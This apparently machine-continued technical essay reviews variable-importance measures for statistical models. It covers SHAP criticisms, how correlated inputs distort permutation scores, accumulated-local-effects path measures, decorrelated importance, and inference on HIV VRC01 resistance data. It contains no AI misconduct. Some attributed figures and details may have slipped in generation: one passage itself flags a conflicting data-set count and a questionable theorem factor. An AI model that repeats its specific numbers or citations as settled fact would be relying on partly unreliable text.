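*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions the Shapley axioms, especially linearity. The paper calls this axiom additivity, and two game theorists described it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, a rule could give the same score to every input that ever contributes and still satisfy the remaining axioms. Such a rule would be useless for a linear model. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP is just as uninformative for a product of $d$ independent inputs, each with mean zero, because it gives every input $f(x)/d$ regardless of that input's value.

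Equal scores are easier to defend for a product than for a sum. Setting any input to its average of zero makes the product zero, so each is equally necessary for the prediction. The size of an input's value is also a poor guide to its importance, because multiplying $x_1$ by 10 and dividing $x_2$ by 10 leaves the product unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn against using SHAP values as advice. Their example is $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a standard normal input. At $x = 1$, the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, so the SHAP value of $x$ is 2. The function is already at its maximum there, but a person who wanted a higher score might conclude that they should increase $x$. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

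Another objection is that a SHAP value of zero does not mean that an input had no influence on the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and nonzero for an irrelevant one. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a small regression example with two independent binary inputs. One version of it makes these predictions:

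| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −2 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. When $x_1 = 1$, the prediction is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. But the SHAP values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The value for $x_1$ is 0 because learning $x_1$ first raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1, learning it after $x_2$ lowers it from 1.5 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

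In this example, SHAP correctly measures how the inputs move the prediction away from the average, but the zero does not mean that $x_1$ is irrelevant. Shapley effects avoid this problem because learning another input never reduces the explained variance, so there are no negative contributions to cancel positive ones. They are 0.75 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. An input's Shapley effect is zero only if its total effect is also zero.

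Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to SHAP's choice of $v(S)$, so they propose keeping the Shapley value but replacing $v$. They point to the theory of voting power, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. Similarly, a set of inputs could be worth 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction. In the example, $x_1$ would then score 1 and $x_2$ would score 0, as they should if the question is which inputs determine the prediction.

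This approach is harder to use when predictions are continuous, because the analyst must decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same. If the tolerance is strict, the analyst has to fix all three inputs at almost every point to guarantee the Ishigami function's prediction. Each input would then score a third, whatever its effect on the variance.

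## Correlated predictors: one linear model, several answers

The inputs of the Ishigami function were independent, so the measures disagreed only because of its curves and interactions. When inputs are correlated, the measures disagree even about a linear model. Zhu and Apley show this with

$$f(x) = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_3,$$

where each input is standard normal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. If $\rho = 0$, all the measures below give $x_j$ a score of $\beta_j^2$, apart from the usual factor of two in permutation importance.

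### Deriving the scores

Marginal permutation gives $x_1$ a score of $2\beta_1^2$, as in the linear baseline. The correlation does not affect this score, because the change in the prediction does not involve $x_2$.

Conditional permutation draws a new value of $x_1$ from its distribution given $x_2$, which is normal with mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. For a given $x_2$, the old and new values are two independent draws from this distribution, so the mean squared change in the prediction is $2\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. The total effect is half of that, $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. Both scores approach zero as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1, however large $\beta_1$ is.

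The main effect of $x_1$ includes the influence of inputs correlated with it. Because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, the average prediction at a given $x_1$ is $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)x_1$. The variance of this average over $x_1$ is $(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)^2$.

Conditional Shapley values are SHAP values in which $v(S)$ is the average prediction given the inputs in $S$. If $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, it adds $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)x_1$. If it comes after, $x_2$ has already provided a best guess of $\rho x_2$ for $x_1$, so $x_1$ adds only $\beta_1(x_1 - \rho x_2)$. The Shapley value is the average of the two,

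$$\phi_1(x) = \Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\beta_2}{2}\Big)x_1 - \frac{\rho\beta_1}{2}x_2.$$

If $\beta_2 = 0$, the model does not use $x_2$. Then $\phi_1 = \beta_1(x_1 - \rho x_2/2)$, with a mean square of $(1 - 3\rho^2/4)\beta_1^2$. By the same argument, $\phi_2 = \rho\beta_1x_2/2$, with a mean square of $\rho^2\beta_1^2/4$. The unused input gets a positive score because it helps to predict $x_1$.

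The table gives the scores for $\rho = 0.9$, $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.5$, with the permutation scores halved.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (unused) | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation, marginal Shapley | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional permutation, total effect | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Main effect | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Conditional permutation ranks $x_3$ first, although its coefficient is half that of $x_1$. The main effect ranks the unused $x_2$ second. The main effect of $x_1$ is also larger than its total effect, so their difference no longer measures interactions.

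These formulas hold the coefficients fixed while the correlation changes. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) instead fixes each input's covariance with the response. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have covariance $\tau$ with the response, the best linear predictor gives each a coefficient of $\tau/(1+\rho)$, because part of each covariance comes through the other input. With $\tau = 0.9$, the marginal permutation importance of each falls from 1.62 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.45 at $\rho = 0.9$. An independent input with a covariance of 0.6 scores 0.72, so it ranks below them at $\rho = 0$ and above them at $\rho = 0.9$. The drop is faster when more inputs share the same information. Correlation therefore changes the marginal scores whenever it changes the fitted coefficients.

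### Shuffled data and extrapolation

The derivations above treat $f$ as correct for every combination of inputs. But an analyst fits $f$ to combinations that occur, and marginal sampling evaluates it at many that do not. With $\rho = 0.9$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the data and 1.41 after shuffling. About a third of the shuffled points are further from the line $x_1 = x_2$ than 99.7% of the real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

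Hooker and colleagues separate two effects of correlation. Shuffling the inputs of a known function breaks the dependence between them, which may or may not suit the analyst's purpose. Shuffling the inputs of an estimated function also adds a bias, because the function's predictions are unreliable away from the data. This is a bias only if the score is meant to estimate the true function's score. If the goal is to audit a fixed model, a strange prediction for an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, is still a fact about the model.

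The main simulation by Hooker and colleagues has ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a linear response with very little noise. The coefficients of $x_1$ to $x_5$ are 1, that of $x_6$ is 0, and those of $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ are 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 observations, then computed marginal permutation importance. They averaged each input's rank over 50 simulated data sets (10, according to a caption).

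With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still gave the correct order, because a linear model fitted to linear data extrapolates well. The bias therefore arises only when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible.

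More data reduced the bias but did not always remove it. In a second simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 to match that of $x_8$, so the three inputs should have had an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. They tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, with 20 data sets for each combination. The ranking became correct in large samples when the correlation was weak, but under strong correlation the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell as the sample grew and never went below 5.

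A smaller example shows how a random forest produces this error. The response is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low contains no training observations, but every tree still makes a prediction there. Some trees split on $x_2$ because it is a good substitute for $x_1$ in the data, and their predictions in this corner come from observations where both inputs are low. Other trees split on $x_1$ and use observations where both are high. The forest averages the two, so its prediction in the corner depends on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many observations into such corners, which makes $x_2$ look important.

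Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions varied much more from one network to another away from the data than near it. Shuffling adds this random variation to the score.

The error can affect which inputs analysts keep, because they often remove the least important input, refit the model and repeat. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both score too high, this procedure keeps both, even though they largely duplicate each other, and discards inputs that would have improved the predictions more.

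### Conditional sampling and refitting

Conditional sampling avoids these empty regions, and it turns out to measure the same thing as refitting the model without the input. Suppose $f$ is the true average response. Without $x_j$, the best possible model predicts the average of $f$ given the other inputs, so its squared error is higher than that of $f$ by

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})\big],$$

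which is the total effect, or half the conditional permutation score. In the linear example, refitting without $x_1$ therefore costs $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.19.

Deleting an input without retraining lacks this property. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) uses the linear formula as the correct answer in a test with 5,000 observations, where $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct score is 0.43, but replacing $x_1$ with its mean in the true function would give 2.25. In the experiments, dropping the input without retraining overestimated importance more as the correlation rose, for both neural networks and boosted trees. The paper's method, which retrains only briefly, stayed accurate.

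Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the paper with Zhou, compare four alternatives to shuffling. These are redrawing the input conditionally, dropping it and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and redrawing it conditionally and retraining. On ten simulated data sets of 200 observations, all four gave about the same ranking for every kind of model. They also prove that the four scores are proportional in linear regression. (The theorem makes the scores from retraining on a shuffled or redrawn column twice as large as those from dropping the column. But the retrained model gives such a column a coefficient near zero, so the scores should be equal.)

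All four methods give lower scores to inputs that are correlated, an effect Hooker and Mentch call compensation. This can hide a whole group of important inputs. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, refitting without one of the two inputs raises the squared error by 0.19, but refitting without both raises it by 3.8. Dividing each score by $\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j})$ recovers $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model, but not in general. Hooker and Mentch consider removing inputs in pairs the most reliable check.

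They also applied both approaches to hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature was important in a random forest's out-of-bag permutation scores but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst using the first ranking might keep temperature and discard the year. But the data set also records how warm the air feels, which is nearly the same information. Temperature could therefore score low after retraining even if the original forest relied on it heavily, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to extrapolation.

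Conditional methods require the distribution of each input given the others. Researchers know this distribution in simulations but usually have to estimate it for real data. For random forests, Strobl and colleagues (2008) proposed shuffling an input only among observations that fall between the same split points on the correlated inputs. Zhu and Apley point out that these groups must be wide when there are many correlated inputs, so some extrapolation remains. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues propose conditional versions of model reliance and of knockoffs, which are artificial inputs that imitate the correlations of the real ones. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

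Retraining avoids modeling the inputs, but Mentch and Zhou found in 2020 that adding a shuffled column can improve a model's predictions when the signal is weak. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider it close to a gold standard to redraw the input conditional on the others and then retrain, although this requires both a model of the inputs and a retrained model.

### True to the model or true to the data

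Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether explanations should be "true to the model or true to the data". Marginal scores describe what the model computes. If $f = x_1$, changing $x_2$ never changes a prediction, so the correct score for $x_2$ is zero. Conditional scores describe how much information an input adds to the others. If $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ closely, then $x_1$ adds little, and 0.19 is the correct score.

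Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a disease from several biomarkers. To decide whether one biomarker is worth measuring, the doctor needs to know whether it improves a prediction that already uses the others, which requires conditional permutation or refitting. The doctor might also ask whether a few cheap tests could replace an expensive one. For this question, Ewald and colleagues describe relative feature importance, which redraws the expensive measurement given only the cheap ones.

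Marginal permutation does not answer either question. Even when the inputs are independent, it does not show whether an input is related to the response on its own. Suppose the response is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the response, but shuffling the values of either one reduces a perfect model's accuracy to chance.

For Shapley values, the choice is less clear. Conditional Shapley values give the unused $x_2$ a score of 0.20, which Zhu and Apley consider a severe drawback. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $\rho = -0.9$, they also give $x_1$ a score of only 0.06, compared with 0.25 for $x_3$, whose coefficient is half as large. But a score for an unused input can be informative, for example when an analyst wants to know whether predictions differ between men and women even though the model leaves out sex. It would be a mistake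 to conclude from that score that the model uses sex.

Hooker and colleagues prefer conditional scores because they treat importance as a property of the data, which marginal scores of flexible models estimate badly. Zhu and Apley take the model as given and consider underestimating an important input at least as serious as extrapolating. Better estimation cannot settle this disagreement, because even with the exact linear function and no estimation error, $x_1$ has a marginal score of 1 and a conditional score of 0.19.

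### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley keep the value $\beta_j^2$ but compute it from small changes that stay close to the data. The idea comes from accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which they introduced in 2020 to show how a prediction changes along one input.

To draw an ALE plot for $x_j$, the analyst divides its range into intervals with endpoints $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, each containing about the same number of observations. For every observation in interval $k$, the analyst moves $x_j$ from the lower endpoint to the upper one, leaves the other inputs alone, and records the change in the prediction. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve

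$$g_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ in interval } k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of observations in interval $k$. The variance of this curve over the data is the ALE main effect.

In the linear model, each change equals $\beta_j$ times the width of the interval, so the curve is a straight line with slope $\beta_j$ and its variance is $\beta_j^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the unused $x_2$, as marginal permutation does, but without moving any observation further than the width of its own interval.

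A single curve, like an average slope, misses interactions such as $f = x_1x_2$ with independent inputs. Zhu and Apley therefore skip the averaging and link one change from each interval to form a path. Accumulating the changes along each path gives one curve per path. They then shift the curves to meet at a point near the middle of the range and define the total effect as the variance over all the curves.

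The result depends on which changes form a path. The simplest rule is to sort the changes within each interval by size, then join the smallest changes from all the intervals into the first path, the second smallest into the second, and so on. In the product example, the path at a given percentile is a straight line whose slope is that percentile of $x_2$. The variance of all these lines is 1, which is the correct total effect.

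### Seven properties and a theorem

Zhu and Apley designed the path measures to satisfy seven requirements:

- The scores should not take too long to compute, even for large data sets.
- They should not require extrapolation.
- An input that does not appear in $f$ should score zero.
- The total effect should be at least as large as the main effect, and equal to it only if the input has no interactions.
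- If $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j})$, the score should depend only on $f_j$. This property is called additive recovery.
- The analyst should not have to fit any further models to $f$ or to the data.
- The analyst should not have to model the distribution of the inputs.

The fifth requirement settles the dispute over correlation in advance because it rules out any score of $x_1$ that depends on $\rho$ in the linear model. It also rules out scores that add up to the variance of $f$.

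Their main theorem proves the fourth and fifth properties. For a randomly chosen path $U$, let $g_j(X_j, U)$ be its height at $X_j$. The variance splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[g_j(X_j,U)\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_j \mid X_j]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g_j \mid X_j)\big].$$

Averaging over the paths at each value of $x_j$ gives the ALE curve, up to a constant, so the first part is the main effect. The second part measures how far the paths spread. It is zero only if the change in $f$ along $x_j$ never depends on the other inputs, meaning $x_j$ has no interactions. In that case, both effects equal $\mathrm{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$.

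Sorting by size works badly when $f$ is noisy. Suppose the fitted function is $x_1 + x_2$ plus small random errors, as a random forest might produce. The first path then accumulates the most negative error from every interval, and the last path accumulates the most positive. The paths spread apart, and the total effect becomes much larger than the main effect even though the true function has no interaction.

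Zhu and Apley reduce this inflation by linking observations whose other inputs are similar, so that the errors along a path tend to cancel. With two inputs, they sort the observations by the other input. With more inputs, they repeatedly split the observations in every interval at the median of one input. For each split, they choose the input whose two halves differ most in their average changes, because that input probably interacts with $x_j$. They stop when each group has one observation per interval, and each group becomes a path.

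### Simulations and running times

Zhu and Apley first tested the measures on two inputs lying close to the line $x_1 = x_2$. The response was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. They generated 100 data sets of 200 observations and fitted a neural network to each. The table shows square roots of the scores, with standard deviations over the 100 networks in brackets. The correct values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.29 and 0.30, or 0.41 and 0.43 for permutation, whose scores are doubled before the square root is taken.

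| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected paths | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Marginal permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |

All the networks had been tuned to predict well near the data, but for one of them, $x_1$ received almost all the importance under Shapley scoring.

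The second test had 10,000 observations and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The separate effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ had equal variances, $x_1$ and $x_2$ also interacted, and $x_4$ was irrelevant. All the total-effect measures ranked the inputs sensibly for a neural network. A random forest with the same accuracy, an $R^2$ of about 0.97, gave the following square-root scores, with the permutation scores divided by √2.

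| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total effect | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Connected paths | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Paths sorted by size | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |
| Marginal permutation | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| Marginal Shapley | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

Permutation and Shapley scores are both higher for $x_3$ than for $x_2$, and $x_3$ has the highest Shapley score. The Shapley scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ should be lower than their total effects, because each gets only part of the interaction, but still higher than the score of $x_3$. The forest was much less accurate than the network on test data with independent inputs, which supports extrapolation as the explanation. Scores from the sorted paths rank the inputs correctly but are inflated by noise.

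These tests favour the path measures in one respect, because Zhu and Apley define the correct answer by additive recovery and leave out conditional measures, which they consider unsuitable. The results are good evidence that connected paths estimate this quantity better than marginal sampling does, but they don't show that it is the right quantity to estimate.

On real data the two kinds of score were more alike. Zhu and Apley fitted a neural network to 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals, and every measure ranked the hour of the day first. Whether it was a working day had a square-root score of only 0.09 for its main effect but 0.56 for its total effect, the second highest. The gap comes mostly from an interaction with the hour, since the morning and evening peaks disappear on days off. Shapley values ranked the working day fourth.

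The path measures are also fast because they need only two predictions per observation for each input, however many intervals there are. On a laptop, the connected version took up to three seconds per input for the two larger data sets. Permutation took between 10 seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took between 12 and 40 minutes. Permutation was slower than the path measures because Zhu and Apley shuffled each input 50 times. A single shuffle needs about as many predictions as the path measures.

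Strong correlation can still cause problems for methods that stay close to the data. A local change moves $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed, and when the two almost always move together, the data contain little information about the effect of such a change. In linear regression, the standard error of $\beta_1$ grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$. Any method that tries to estimate $\beta_1^2$ is subject to this uncertainty.

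### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, accept this cost openly. They start from the refitting measure LOCO and object that its score approaches zero as inputs become more correlated, which they call correlation bias. Their alternative asks how much dropping $x_j$ would matter if $x_j$ were independent of the other inputs and the average response $\mu$ stayed the same function of all of them. With $z$ for the other inputs, the score is

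$$\psi_0 = \iint \big(\mu(x_j,z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2\,p(x_j)\,p(z)\,dx_j\,dz, \qquad \mu_0(z) = \int \mu(x_j,z)\,p(x_j)\,dx_j.$$

This is the total effect of $x_j$ after replacing the real joint distribution with an independent one. In the linear example it gives $\beta_1^2$, the same as marginal permutation and the path measures.

These three measures agree on additive functions but can differ when inputs interact. The scores below are for $x_1$ when $f = x_1x_2$ and the inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Permutation scores are halved, and $f$ is treated as the true average response.

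| Measure | Formula | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation, refitting | $1-\rho^2$ | 1 | 0.19 |
| Paths sorted by size | $1-\rho^2/2$ | 1 | 0.60 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal permutation | $1+\rho^2$ | 1 | 1.81 |

The marginal permutation score rises because extreme values of $x_1$ tend to occur together with extreme values of $x_2$, so shuffling $x_1$ changes the product a great deal. Only the decorrelated score does not depend on $\rho$. Additive recovery does not prevent the path measure from depending on $\rho$ here, because neither input has an additive effect.

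Estimating $\psi_0$ brings back the extrapolation problem, because $\mu_0(z)$ averages over combinations of inputs that may never occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman derive an estimator that is efficient in theory, but they find that it can behave poorly when the inputs are highly correlated. They suggest simpler versions, but each has its own weakness.

One version first discards the other inputs whose correlation with $x_j$ is above 0.5, then applies LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this somewhat ad hoc, and the linear example shows why. The method discards $x_1$ before scoring the unused $x_2$, which then scores 0.81 because it is correlated with $x_1$.

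Verdinelli and Wasserman's main solution assumes that $\mu$ is linear in $x_j$, with a slope that can vary with the other inputs, plus an arbitrary function of those inputs. The score is still hard to estimate under this assumption, so they propose two simpler models. The first uses the same slope everywhere. The analyst removes from both $x_j$ and the response whatever the other inputs can predict, regresses what is left of the response on what is left of $x_j$ to get $\beta_j$, and reports $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$. The straight line determines the predictions where there are no data. This works if the slope really is constant, but for $f = x_1x_2$ the estimated slope is zero, and so is the score. The second model adds products of $x_j$ with the other inputs and gives the correct score of 1.

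Verdinelli and Wasserman later turned their position into axioms. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) lists three of them. A score should be zero exactly when the average response does not depend on the input, should not change with the correlation between that input and the others, and should equal $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model. The paper objects that the second axiom does not suit every purpose. For example, a doctor choosing which biomarkers to measure would want the score to fall when another test already provides the same information.

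## HIV antibody data: from the fitted model to the population

A doctor choosing which biomarkers to measure cares about future patients rather than one fitted model. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Brian Williamson and colleagues therefore compare the best possible prediction functions with and without a given input. Both functions are properties of the population, like average height, and fitted models only estimate them.

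The application concerns VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many strains of HIV. Two randomised trials tested whether VRC01 prevents infection, and one aim was to learn how its protection varies with the virus's amino acid sequence. There were about 800 candidate sequence features, too many to test one by one with adequate statistical power, so the researchers needed a shortlist of features that predict resistance among viruses in general.

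### The best function with and without an input

Let $V(f)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts the response in the population. Let $f_0$ be the function with the highest $V$, and $f_{0,-j}$ the best function that ignores $x_j$. The importance of $x_j$ is

$$\psi_j = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-j}).$$

It cannot be negative, because ignoring an input only narrows the choice of functions.

If $V$ is $R^2$, then $V(f) = 1 - E[(Y-f(X))^2]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The best function is the average response given all the inputs, $\mu$, and the best one without $x_j$ is the average response given the others, $\mu_{-j}$. As with refitting in the section on correlated predictors, leaving out $x_j$ raises the squared error by its total effect, so

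$$\psi_j = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu \mid X_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The definition also works for groups of inputs and for other measures of accuracy. In one simulation by Williamson and colleagues, the best classifier loses 13.6 percentage points of accuracy without $x_1$. When $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.7 with an irrelevant input, the loss is only 8.1 points, but removing both inputs still lowers accuracy by 13.6 points.

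### Plugging in fitted models

To estimate $\psi_j$, an analyst trains one model on all the inputs and another without $x_j$, then subtracts the second $R^2$ from the first. Estimates that plug in flexible models often inherit the models' errors and need a correction. This one does not, because $\mu$ maximises $R^2$, and near a maximum small errors have very little effect:

$$V(\mu) - V(f) = \frac{E[(f-\mu)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

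If the response has variance 1, a fitted function with a typical error of 0.1 loses only 0.01 of $R^2$. The sampling error of $R^2$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so this loss becomes negligible in comparison if the function's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1.

A correction is necessary when $V$ itself contains an unknown function. For example, $f$ might be a rule that decides which patients receive a drug, and $V(f)$ the average outcome if every patient followed the rule. Nobody observes a patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive, so the analyst needs a model $Q(a,x)$ of the average outcome for treatment $a$ and patient type $x$. The one-step estimator is

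$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[Q(f(X_i),X_i) + \frac{1\{A_i=f(X_i)\}}{g(A_i,X_i)}\big(Y_i - Q(f(X_i),X_i)\big)\right],$$

where $A_i$ is the treatment the patient received and $g$ the estimated probability of receiving it. The second term corrects $Q$ with its errors on patients whose treatment happened to follow the rule. Patients who were unlikely to receive that treatment get more weight, because they stand in for similar patients who did not.

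Even for $R^2$, a flexible model looks more accurate on its own training data than it really is. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into folds, testing models on each fold after training them on the others, and averaging the results. Williamson and colleagues tested cross-fitting on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. When they evaluated random forests on the training data, the 95% confidence intervals for AUC-based importance contained the true value less than half the time, and sometimes never. With cross-fitting, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew.

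The interval itself comes from comparing the two models' errors on each observation. With $d_i = (y_i - f_{-j}(x_i))^2 - (y_i - f(x_i))^2$, it is

$$\hat\psi_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \text{variance of } \frac{d_i - \hat\psi_j(y_i-\bar y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The term with $\bar y$ accounts for uncertainty in the variance of the response.

### Why zero importance breaks the interval

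If $x_j$ adds nothing to the other inputs, $\mu$ and $\mu_{-j}$ are the same function. Their errors are then identical on every observation, so the true value of $\tau$ is zero. The estimate reflects only the difference between the two models' training errors, which need not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. The usual interval therefore fails for testing whether an input is irrelevant.

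Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the two $R^2$ values on separate halves of the data. Each estimate varies from sample to sample even if the best functions are identical, so the standard error of their difference does not vanish. Analysts can still use cross-fitting within each half. The test requires only that the inputs together have some predictive value.

Sample splitting greatly reduces power. Suppose there are 1,000 normally distributed observations, the inputs explain half of the variance, and $x_j$ has an importance of 0.02. If the analyst knew both of the best functions, the standard error would be about 0.006 when they were evaluated on the same data and 0.045 with sample splitting. The true importance is about three standard errors above zero in the first case but less than half a standard error above zero in the second. Williamson and colleagues call a more powerful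 test an important unresolved need.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. An analyst can then test whether $\psi_j$ exceeds some minimum that matters in practice.

### Which viral features predict resistance

Magaret, Benkeser and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features*, analysed 611 pseudoviruses, laboratory viruses that carry HIV's envelope protein. They measured resistance mainly by the IC50, the concentration of VRC01 that halves a virus's replication. They counted a virus as resistant if its IC50 was too high for the laboratory to measure, which was true of 16% of the viruses.

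The researchers sorted the inputs into 13 groups. One group contained the sites where VRC01 binds, and another contained the sites where the virus binds CD4, its receptor on human cells. Others described exposed surface sites, sites where sugars attach, the viral subtype, the length of the protein and its number of cysteines. Every analysis also included the geographic region the virus came from.

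They split the data at random into halves of 306 and 305 viruses and used the Super Learner, a weighted average of many models with weights chosen by cross-validation. To score an input, they trained one Super Learner to predict the response from all the inputs, and a second to predict the first one's fitted values from the other inputs. The second estimates $\mu_{-j}$, because $\mu_{-j}$ is the average of $\mu$ over $x_j$ given the other inputs. They averaged the scores over ten folds and then over the two halves.

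When they trained the Super Learner on one half and tested it on the other, it had an average AUC of 0.868 for resistance and an average $R^2$ of 0.355 for the logarithm of the IC50. The VRC01 and CD4 binding sites were the most important groups for both outcomes. The scores of individual amino acids were much less certain. The table shows four results for resistance, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. The p-values are for each input's association with resistance when the only other input is region.

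| Input | Importance | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine at site 456 | 0.045 | −0.014 to 0.104 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Asparagine at site 280 | 0.018 | −0.041 to 0.077 | 1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Glycine at site 459 | 0.013 | −0.040 to 0.066 | 6 × 10⁻³³ |
| Tryptophan at site 456 | −0.013 | −0.066 to 0.040 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Arginine at site 456 had the highest estimated importance of any input, yet its interval includes zero. Of the 34 estimates that Magaret and colleagues report for this outcome, 19 are negative, although true importance cannot be negative. The tiny p-values are compatible with these results because a site holds only one amino acid, so the inputs that record tryptophan or histidine at site 456 largely show whether arginine is there. Removing only the arginine input therefore loses little information.

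The scores for the logarithm of the IC50 have a more serious problem. The 18 reported inputs score between 0.103 and 0.204, and the lowest of them ranks 768th. Nearly all of the roughly 800 inputs would therefore each explain at least a tenth of the variance beyond what the other inputs explain, yet the model explained only about a third in total. This is hard to believe, especially for amino acids that occur in only a few viruses.

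A likely explanation is that the second Super Learner reproduces the first one's fitted values imperfectly even when the missing input is useless, and the resulting loss of accuracy counts as importance. The standard errors do not include this error. The input ranked 768th, asparagine at site 655, has an interval of 0.062 to 0.144, which seems to rule out zero importance. An error common to all the inputs could leave their ranking intact but would make the intervals wrong.

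Magaret and colleagues reported the 42 inputs that ranked in the top 50 by either this score or a combination of model-specific scores, and whose association with the outcome was significant after correction for multiple tests. According to *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool*, the main analysis of viral sequences in the trials focuses on these top-ranked features.

A further test suggests that a short list of inputs is enough for prediction. Magaret and colleagues used the lasso to choose five inputs in each half of the data and tested each resulting model on the other half. The AUCs were 0.865 and 0.845, about the same as for a lasso that could use every input (0.843 and 0.866).

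### Importance beyond geography and beyond everything else

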